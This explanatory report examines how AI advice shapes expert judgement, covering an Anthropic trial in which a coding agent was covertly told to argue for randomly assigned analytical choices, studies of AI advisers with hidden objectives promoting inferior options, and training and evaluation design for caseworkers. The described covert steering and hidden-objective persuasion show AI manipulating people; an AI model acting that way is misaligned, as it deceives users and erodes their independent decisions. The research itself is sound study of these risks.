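Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin set the AI's lean at random in a trial for the AI company Anthropic, which published it in October 2026. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for estimating what effect something had. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the trial. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended either extending its advisory service to all farms or ending it.

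The analysts had to make four choices before the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options, and a competent analyst could defend any of them.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' results, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much farms' results changed over time |
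| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions, and none of them guessed.

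On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose it 72 percentage points more often than the other option. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. However, a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest difference.

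The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, a shift of 17 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The lean also increased by 23 points the share of analysts who recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate, but this could be chance too (p = 0.110). The trial was less able to detect an effect on the recommendation because each analyst made only one, compared with four analytical decisions.

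The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. The four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, but the effect is plausible. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3–4%. If the service helped farms to grow more mainly by spending more, crop yield per hectare might rise by 6% and yield per operating cost by only 1%. An analyst who accepted the agent's choice of measure would then have almost settled the recommendation before considering it directly.

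### What the analysts noticed

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Analysts who left the agent out of their written justifications were not necessarily being dishonest. People explaining a choice of method normally give the reasons for it, not where they heard them. But this means a manager can't treat a well-argued justification as evidence that the writer thought independently. Asking staff how much they relied on the AI won't establish this either, because people are poor judges of their own AI use. In this trial, confidence didn't reveal the agent's influence, because analysts who always followed its lean were as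 sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

The agent rarely had to overcome an existing opinion, because on 77% of the decisions it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it. A confident colleague who spoke first might have had a similar effect, so the trial is not evidence that people defer more to an AI than to a person.

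People can also be satisfied with advice that led them to a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, some of whom consulted AI advisers with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. In financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, those advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87% of participants called one of the two advisers helpful, and 79% said the same of the other. User satisfaction surveys are therefore unlikely to reveal this kind of influence.

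### Fewer serious errors with the agent

Analysts made far fewer serious errors with the agent, which is the case for keeping it. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The report gives neither the number of analysts who worked without AI nor how the researchers chose them, so differences between the two groups may account for some of the gap. It would still be a mistake to ban agents to protect independent judgement without checking what happens to the error rate, because a defensible method borrowed from the agent is usually less harmful than a serious coding error.

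The benefit may depend on how people use the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more of the task completed more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, even if that meant finishing less. The study was small and participants chose how much to delegate, so it doesn't establish that delegation caused the invalid solutions. It also doesn't contradict the lower error rate in the Anthropic trial, because everyone in this study had an agent.

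The 72-point effect may also be larger than an office would see in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side. An agent without such instructions might present both options more evenly, but it would probably still favour some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had done professional analysis for two years or less. People who had worked on farm policy for a decade might have had firmer opinions about whether to measure yield per hectare.

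The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that suits their data, so registering late weakens that protection. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline result on recommendations. Anthropic also makes the agent, so an independent replication would be useful, particularly of the comparison that favours its product.

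### How far AI can move opinions

Research on political persuasion also shows that AI can change people's minds, often more effectively than skilled people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. After a text conversation about a policy, people who talked to an AI moved 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale towards the position argued for than people who talked to elite debaters. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

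The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. An agent that produces a page of arguments in seconds has the same advantage over a human colleague.

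These results aren't directly comparable with the 72 points in the Anthropic trial, because moving someone's opinion along a scale is different from changing which of two options they choose. People in the persuasion experiments had also rated the policy before the conversation, whereas the analysts had often taken no position when the agent stated its preference.

### When several approvals rest on one model

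A minister or board usually sees the finished analysis, with several approvals attached, and takes each approval as a separate judgement. If the approvers all consulted the same AI, their approvals may rest on the same assumptions.

Suppose three departments must each choose between two equally defensible methods. If each is equally likely to choose either method, and they choose independently, all three will agree 25% of the time. If they all use an AI that favours the same method, and follow it 86% of the time as the analysts did, all three will agree 64% of the time. The minister will see unanimous advice much more often, although nobody has more evidence.

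Another review may not reveal the problem. Reviewers who look only for errors will find nothing wrong with a defensible choice, and if they use the same model, its output may reassure them that the choice was sensible. Using a different company's model might help, but the office would have to test whether the two models tend to recommend different methods. A more reliable check is to have one person choose the method without AI, then let an agent help with the code.

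An AI's conclusions can also depend on how staff describe the question. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave AI agents identical numbers under different descriptions, after measuring what the agents already believed about each topic. In all three subject areas, the agents most often reached an affirmative conclusion when the description fitted their prior beliefs, and least often when it went against them. Giving more weight to a result that fits previous evidence can be reasonable, but readers of a briefing need to know that it happened. Staff can check whether the description affected the conclusion by running the analysis again with neutral labels, such as "programme A" instead of "farm subsidy".

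### What to ask about a briefing

A leader can begin by asking which choices the AI proposed, which alternatives staff considered, and what result each alternative gave. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner would want to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under alternatives, and a leader can reasonably expect the same from staff. These questions are more useful than asking whether anyone used AI, since the answer will often be yes and the leader will learn nothing from it about the recommendation.

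Four decisions with two options each produce 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run all of them quickly. If 15 of the 16 favour extending the advisory service, the recommendation hardly depends on the AI's preferences. If only nine do, the choice of method largely determines the recommendation, and the leader should hear the arguments for each method before deciding. The count is not a probability, because some combinations may make more sense than others. Staff should also draw up the list of decisions themselves, or ask someone else to add to it, because an AI may leave out the decision that matters most.

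Leaders should also ask whether somebody can reproduce the result. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists, adds that anyone who delegates data analysis needs to understand which methods the agent used and which files it opened. Leaders don't have to check the methods and files themselves, but they should know who did. If nobody did, a signature on the briefing is not evidence that the analysis is sound.

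### Uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence

Intelligence briefings make these questions more urgent, because a minister may have to act on them quickly and can rarely inspect the underlying material. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, examines how to communicate such intelligence. Two parts of the British intelligence system, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned it. The report drew on seven months of research across intelligence agencies and government departments, according to Tsolova's *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI* (2024). Its recommendations include continuous monitoring of the systems and guidance to help strategic decision-makers understand the uncertainties that AI introduces, according to National Technology News'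 *Alan Turing Institute urges UK Government to use AI tools for security*.

One such uncertainty is how often the system fails to detect something that is present. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that a foreign army has moved missiles to a base, and image-recognition software then finds none. In tests, the software detected missiles 80% of the time when they were present and never raised a false alarm. In 100 such situations, missiles would be present in 50, and the software would miss them in 10 of those. It would also find nothing in the 50 cases without missiles. Missiles would therefore be present in 10 of the 60 cases where it found nothing, or one in six.

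"AI analysis found no missiles" is true but could badly mislead a minister. A better briefing would put the remaining chance that missiles are present at about one in six, and explain that this assumes the software works as well on the new images as it did in tests. It should keep that uncertainty separate from doubts about the analysts' choices, such as starting from an even chance. If they had started from 80%, the same search would have left a chance of about 44%. If the AI suggested the starting figure, the minister should know that and the figure the analysts would have chosen without it.

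## Designing training for decision-makers

A course that makes the grants office's caseworkers more sceptical of the AI could lead them to make more mistakes. In the two-step test, they got 866 claims right. They switched to the AI's answer on 60% of the 170 claims where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer on 70% of the 120 claims where only they were right. If, after the course, they kept their own right answers 80% of the time but accepted the AI's right answers only 50% of the time, they would gain 12 claims and lose 17, and the total would fall to 861. The 10-point increase in resistance to wrong advice would raise the total only if acceptance of right advice fell by less than about 7 points.

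Few trials of training have measured how well people understand the limits of both human and AI judgement. The courses have also taught very different things, from how to state a probability to what one particular system gets wrong, so saying that staff have "had AI training" gives little idea of what they were taught.

### Judging one's own certainty

The best-known evidence that people can learn to judge their own certainty comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a course on probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The course took less than an hour, and people who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than people who did not. At the grants office, a 10% improvement would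 lower the caseworkers' Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.144.

Other short courses teach people to notice biases such as looking only for evidence that fits a first impression. Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a computer game reduced the biases they measured by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months later. An instructional video had a smaller but also lasting effect. People might do better on tests of bias without making better decisions at work, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave the training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted its initial hypothesis. The timing depended on course schedules rather than chance, so this is slightly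 weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

None of these courses involved advice from an AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether better self-assessment also helps people use such advice. The 249 online participants answered hard logic questions, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. They did two batches of six questions, with four more in between. For half of the participants, these four were a tutorial that revealed the right answer and explained any mistake. The others answered them without feedback. The session took about half an hour.

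After each batch, participants estimated how many of the six questions they had got right. Among the 87 people who misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in these estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the tutorial had no statistically significant effect on how many questions people got right in the second batch or how well they handled advice that contradicted them.

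Even the improvement in self-assessment is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared these people only with their own earlier results. Anyone who misjudged their first score partly through bad luck would probably have judged the second more accurately even without a tutorial. The same problem affects a more worrying result. People who underestimated themselves got 73% of questions right before the tutorial and 55% after it, while those who overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the first group overconfident or put them off using the AI. But people who guess a few answers correctly tend to score well and underestimate their score, so this group's results would probably have fallen anyway.

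The researchers recommend showing people both their own and the AI's strengths and weaknesses. This advice is sensible even if the tutorial did no harm, because a caseworker who sees only their own mistakes may defer too much to the AI, and one who sees only the AI's mistakes may start to ignore it.

### Warnings

The simplest training is an on-screen warning that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants pretended to be doctors and decided whether pictures of tissue showed an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, which all had the same mix of colours, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

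The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
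| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

In the first experiment, "20% wrong" seemed to work better than the equivalent "80% correct", so Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors. But the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's pictures.

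The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people once the AI was off, because the warned group then did about as well as people who had never had AI advice, while the unwarned group did significantly worse. But the direct test of the warning is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly. A general warning probably helps a little, but an office can't rely on it.

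In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI advice said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, so their main problem was not a belief that the AI was infallible. They still made errors on about a third of the pictures where its advice was wrong, while people without AI made almost none. The experiments can't show whether warnings cause people to reject good advice, because the task was so easy that participants hardly needed advice.

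A warning can also make people check more without deciding better. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to use an AI's ratings to help them choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the AI overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some participants read that similar systems make errors and were told to check all the relevant information. Others read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it.

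In the first task, people who read about errors opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group that got only basic instructions. However, Kupfer and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of their choices. The group that read about errors picked 4.4 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the other group picked 4.1 for the first job and 4.5 for the second. The people who read about errors still rated their own decisions more highly. The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they didn't check more or choose better.

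Checking may still be useful. People who looked at more detail tended to choose better applicants, and average scores were already above four out of five, which left little room to improve. But a manager who judges a warning by how many documents staff open, or by how careful staff feel, could easily think it had worked when it had not.

### Experiencing failures

Seeing a system fail may affect people more than reading that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking. Kupfer and colleagues cite two more process-control studies in which similar training led people to rely less on the system, which is an improvement only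 if they had been relying on it too much.

Newer evidence is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less often. They also cite earlier work suggesting that a bad first impression can put people off a good system. In a tutorial by He and colleagues, the AI gave wrong advice on two of the four questions, and the tutorial did not clearly improve people's use of advice overall. The participants who noticed the AI's mistakes about tissue samples often followed its advice anyway. None of these studies compared a failure that a trainer explains with one that people merely notice, so it isn't clear how much the explanation adds.

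A course that teaches from the AI's errors has to show them more often than caseworkers will see them at work. In 20 randomly chosen claims, the grants office's AI would be wrong on about three, which is too few to learn much from. If the trainer includes eight wrong recommendations instead, caseworkers may conclude that the AI is wrong 40% of the time. The trainer should tell them the true error rate and also include claims on which the AI was right and most caseworkers were wrong.

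### Learning where a particular system fails

A caseworker who knows that the AI is wrong on 15% of claims still doesn't know which ones. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people to recognize such cases. They collected answers from 25 people working alone and with an AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people should have relied on the AI more, or less, than they did. A language model described each group in words, and the software refined the description by looking for cases that didn't fit it.

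Participants began with a one-page card giving the AI's average accuracy, people's average accuracy and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of case. In each lesson, they first answered an example with the AI's advice available, and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of the group the example came from, the accuracy of people and the AI on that group, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI there, and more examples. At the end, participants repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong.

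The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right on 79% of the photographs, and people alone on 78.5%. People using the AI got 77.2% right without the lessons and 82.6% with them, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

In the other task, answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, the lessons had no effect. People using the AI scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI did so much better than people (72.9% to 52.8%) that there was little to teach, and that its explanations often showed when it was unsure. The lessons may therefore help most when people and the AI are about equally good, as the grants office's caseworkers and AI nearly are.

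It is also unclear which part of the lessons helped. People given a simpler version, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, got 80.4% of the traffic-light photographs right. This version also took its examples from groups found by another algorithm. People given the full lessons did better, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Everyone saw the card, including people who had no lessons, so the experiment didn't measure the card's effect.

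There is some reason to tell people the rule rather than leave them to find it. In earlier research by the same team, participants wrote their own descriptions of where an AI did badly or especially well, and only half of them got these right. The participants who got them right went on to perform significantly better.

The grants office can write such lessons without an algorithm by sorting its 1,000 audited claims by hand. Suppose the trainer finds two groups in which the caseworkers and the AI differ a lot. "Current habits" refers to the 60% and 70% from the two-step test.

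| | A relative pays the rent | More than 30 pages of bank statements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 130 |
| Only the caseworker right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 5 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Claims in the group | 60 | 200 |
| Right decisions with current habits | 47 | 167 |
| Rule to teach | Keep your own answer | Take the AI's answer |
| Right decisions if everyone follows the rule | 50 | 180 |

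Together, the two rules would raise the office's total from 866 to 882. The rule about bank statements would add more than four times as much as the other rule, although stories about an AI that can't understand why a sister pays the rent make a memorable lesson. As with the rule about overrides, the office should check both rules on new claims before teaching them.

### General courses on AI

Many organisations instead buy a general course on what AI is, how to write prompts and why to be critical of the output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed such a course, which lasted 20 hours and covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult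 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each.

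The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course doesn't make wrong advice harmless, but it can't show that the course failed, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from good advice helping the first rather than bad advice harming the second. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, which goes further than their design allows.

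Shorter and more specific teaching has had some success. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, a brief session on how a model's accuracy can drop on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model, but only for such data. In another, a lesson on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who were already good at the task, but made no difference to the rest.

Officer training may be an example of general education that works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.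 In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as sex and age.

Cadets learn about AI and about decisions under pressure, but this comparison with the public can't show that their training made the difference. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

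The cadets were also far better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely above chance. Someone who can identify an aircraft has less reason to follow wrong advice, whatever they know about AI. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. In the same analysis, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which is evidence against AI education as the explanation.

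Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that training that reduces automation bias may leave algorithm aversion unchanged. This conclusion is plausible, but their totals roughly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The totals therefore seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

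The public's answers came from the aircraft study mentioned earlier (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), in which people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much. If the knowledge itself has that effect, an afternoon's introduction to AI could make sceptics trust it too readily. The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that an introduction has this effect. It also had few real experts, since only 25 of its 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The finding is still a reason to give caseworkers more than an impressive demonstration.

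### A course for the grants office

The following course takes about four hours, plus some preparation. It uses only claims that auditors have already reopened, and the office sets aside other audited claims to test whether the course worked.

| Part | Length | Cases | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Spread over a week | 40 claims, decided without AI and with a confidence level for each | None yet |
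| 1. Your own record | 1 hour | The same 40 claims | Accuracy at each confidence level and for each type of claim |
| 2. Where this AI fails | 90 minutes | Six groups of claims, with three examples of each | Who was right, the rule for the group, and the accuracy of caseworkers and the AI |
| 3. Practice with advice | 90 minutes | 24 claims, answered before and after seeing the AI's recommendation | The right answer after each claim, and whether switching or holding firm helped |
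| Refresher | 20 minutes a month | Ten new claims | As in session 3 |

**Session 1** comes first because caseworkers need to know where they are weak before they can decide when to defer. Forty claims are too few to measure one person's calibration, so the trainer should show each caseworker their own results beside the whole team's. The trainer then teaches caseworkers to start from a base rate. For example, if the team gets 65% of self-employed claims right, a caseworker needs a particular reason to write 90% on one of them. Results from the forecasting tournament support this kind of teaching for predictions about world events. Nobody has shown that such teaching helps caseworkers use AI advice, and He and colleagues' results suggest that better self-assessment may not be enough.

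**Session 2** follows the lessons that Mozannar and colleagues designed, including the card and the second attempt at lessons people got wrong. At least two of the six rules should tell caseworkers to accept the AI's answer. This session has the most direct evidence, but only from one success and one failure among online participants tested soon after the lessons. Experienced caseworkers may already know some of the rules, or may refuse to believe them, so the trainer should bring the files and let caseworkers argue about them.

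**Session 3** uses eight claims on which the AI was wrong, eight on which it was right and most caseworkers were wrong, and eight routine ones. Half of the AI's errors should be wrong refusals, since people may correct those less readily than wrong payments, and some of the errors should be labelled "confident". In one claim, the tax record should be missing and the AI's summary should not mention it. In two or three others, the AI should have based its recommendation on a document the caseworker has already weighed, so that the trainer can explain why the recommendation doesn't count as new evidence. Telling the Danish doctors about such an overlap made almost no difference, and it is not known whether practice works better. Evidence from process control suggests that seeing the AI fail will make caseworkers check more, but not that they will decide more claims correctly.

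The monthly interval for refreshers is largely a guess. The effects of debiasing training lasted at least two months, but the trials of onboarding and tutorials tested people in the same session as the training, so they don't show how fast caseworkers forget a rule. An update to the AI is a better reason for a refresher than a fixed schedule, because a caseworker who still follows the rules for the old version could accept the new version's errors with more confidence than someone who never took the course. The office should withdraw the old rules on the day of the update and issue new ones once it has retested the AI.

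The office can also put a short warning next to the recommendation. Vicente and Matute tested general warnings. A specific one, such as "often wrong when a relative pays the rent", would at least give caseworkers the information that the study's participants lacked. It is easy to add, but nobody has tested it in an office like this one, and staff may stop reading it.

The course leaves out a general introduction to AI and a lecture on personal responsibility. The office may need to cover both for legal reasons, but it has little evidence that either would reduce errors.

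### A shorter version for senior leaders

The head of the office and the board need to judge reports and briefings, and 75 minutes is enough to practise that. They don't decide claims, so practising on 24 of them would be a poor use of their time.

The session starts with ten statements about the office's own results, such as "more than half of last month's overrides were right". Leaders write down whether each statement is true and how sure they are, discuss their answers with a colleague, and may revise them before seeing the real figures. In the share-price experiment, talking to peers improved executives' forecasts, which gives some support for including the discussion. Ten answers are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but a director who was 95% sure and wrong about their own office will probably remember it.

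Leaders then read a two-page briefing on whether the hardship fund should judge farmers' incomes over three months or twelve. Without telling them, the trainer gives half of them a version written with an AI that favoured three months, and the other half a version written with an AI that favoured twelve. The leaders vote, compare the two versions and list the choices the AI made in each. With a dozen people, the vote is only a demonstration, and no trial has tested whether the exercise makes leaders question the next briefing.

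The last 15 minutes should cover which decisions staff must justify in writing. If caseworkers must justify every decision to override the AI but never a decision to accept its answer, they will have a good reason to accept it even when, under the rules from session 2, they should keep their own.

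## Testing whether the training worked

Once some of its caseworkers have taken the four-hour course, the grants office needs to find out whether the course helps them decide more claims correctly. Neither their opinion of the course nor a quiz can show this. A caseworker may remember that the AI often goes wrong when a relative pays the rent and still accept its answer on the next such claim. The office also can't assume that a course works because it sounds sensible. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention made people's reliance on AI more appropriate, five that it made it less appropriate, and six that it had no clear effect.

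The office should count the correct final decisions on claims that the auditors have already checked, and also use the two reliance measures from the two-step test. It should commit to these measures in writing before it sees any results.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose the office tries two courses. The warnings course consists mostly of stories about AI failures, while the rules course teaches which claims this particular AI gets wrong.

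| | No course | Warnings course | Rules course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer (170 claims) | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Keeps own right answer (120 claims) | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 680 + 102 + 84 = 866 | 680 + 68 + 108 = 856 | 680 + 119 + 96 = 895 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The warnings course leaves the office 10 claims worse off than no course. It cuts the number of right answers that caseworkers give up for wrong ones from 36 to 12, but they also reject 34 more right answers that they needed. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise a two-thirds fall in over-reliance, twice the fall from the rules course. The ratio used in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* would also mislead the office. It is 4 for the warnings course (40% divided by 10%) and 3.5 for the rules course, although the rules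 course produces 39 more right decisions.

*Signal detection theory* separates the two things that a course can change. Imagine that each recommendation strikes a caseworker as more or less convincing, and that right ones are more convincing on average. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the average right recommendation and the average wrong one, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is how convincing a recommendation has to be before the caseworker accepts it, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A higher c means more suspicion. If caseworkers accept a share H of the right advice and a share F of the wrong advice, then

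d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. For untrained caseworkers, Z(60%) is 0.253 and Z(30%) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14.

Caseworkers who became more suspicious without learning anything would keep their d′ of 0.78. If they held firm on 90% of the claims where only they were right, they would accept just 31% of the AI's correct advice on claims they had got wrong, and the office would get 840 claims right. Caseworkers did better than that after the warnings course, so they had learned something. With their new d′ of 1.03 and their old criterion, they would have got about 879 right. The office could therefore keep the material and add cases in which the AI was right and the caseworkers were wrong.

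Suspicion of the AI does considerable harm here because the AI is better at the task than the caseworkers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in the same way, finds that a general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when the person is more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual figures for accuracy and agreement can completely miss a change in the criterion, and that expertise does not protect people from this change.

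This problem has already arisen in research on misinformation. More than a million people have played Bad News, a free online game in which players spread fake news to learn how others do it. *Good News about Bad News* reported a randomised trial in which the game had a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how people rated misleading headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) gives the results when researchers separated discrimination from suspicion in the same data. Players had become more suspicious of headlines in general, by 0.47 standard deviations, but their improvement in telling true from false was only 0.09 and could have been chance. An earlier reanalysis of the game's trials found this pattern in all but two cases, though some later trials have found small gains in discrimination.

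### Setting up the trial

A lottery should decide who takes the course first. If caseworkers volunteer, the keenest will go first, and they may have been improving anyway. If managers send the weakest, many will do better next time because their earlier results were partly bad luck. Where caseworkers share an office and talk about their claims, it is safer to draw lots between whole teams, because a rule such as "take the AI's answer on long bank statements" will quickly spread to colleagues who haven't taken the course.

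The other group should spend the same four hours on a different course, such as one on writing clearer decision letters. Otherwise the trained group might do better only because it had a break from routine, got extra practice or felt watched. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes teaching AI literacy by exposing students to AI failures, says a proper test of its method would need two comparison groups, one that only learns facts about AI and one that gets no teaching. Including a facts-only group would also let the grants office check whether its own course works better than the cheaper general introduction it could buy instead.

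Both groups then decide the same claims, none of which appeared in the course. Some claims should come from the six groups of claims that the course covered and the rest from outside them, to show whether caseworkers learned anything beyond the rules. The test should include both right and wrong recommendations. The wrong ones should have the usual mix of refusals and payments, because von Felten and colleagues found that people judged an AI's advice less well when its errors were mostly in one direction.

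An office that tests people before and after a course needs two sets of claims, and if the second set is easier, scores may rise even if people learned nothing. This may explain one of the two exceptions in the Bad News research. In that study, 1,002 people in India became clearly better at telling true headlines from false, but they all saw one set of headlines before the game and the other afterwards. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, they found no improvement.

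Swapping the sets helps only if the analysis then compares like with like. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested a 30-minute course on recognising AI-generated images with 32 US intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images before the course and 40 after it. One group saw set A first and the other saw set B first. The paper's regression implies these average scores:

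| | Before the course | After the course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% (group that began with A) | 78% (group that began with B) | +6 |
| Set B | 68% (group that began with B) | 73% (group that began with A) | +5 |

The group that began with set A improved by 1 point and the group that began with set B improved by 10. Kamali and colleagues present the 9-point difference as the effect of the course. But one group had moved on to harder images and the other to easier ones, so the 9 points reflect the difficulty of the images and not the teaching. Comparing scores on the same set before and after the course gives a gain of 5 or 6 points. Kamali and colleagues also credit the course with gains of 14 points on real photographs and 4 on AI-generated images. The same correction changes these to about 3 and 8, so most of the gain was on AI-generated images.

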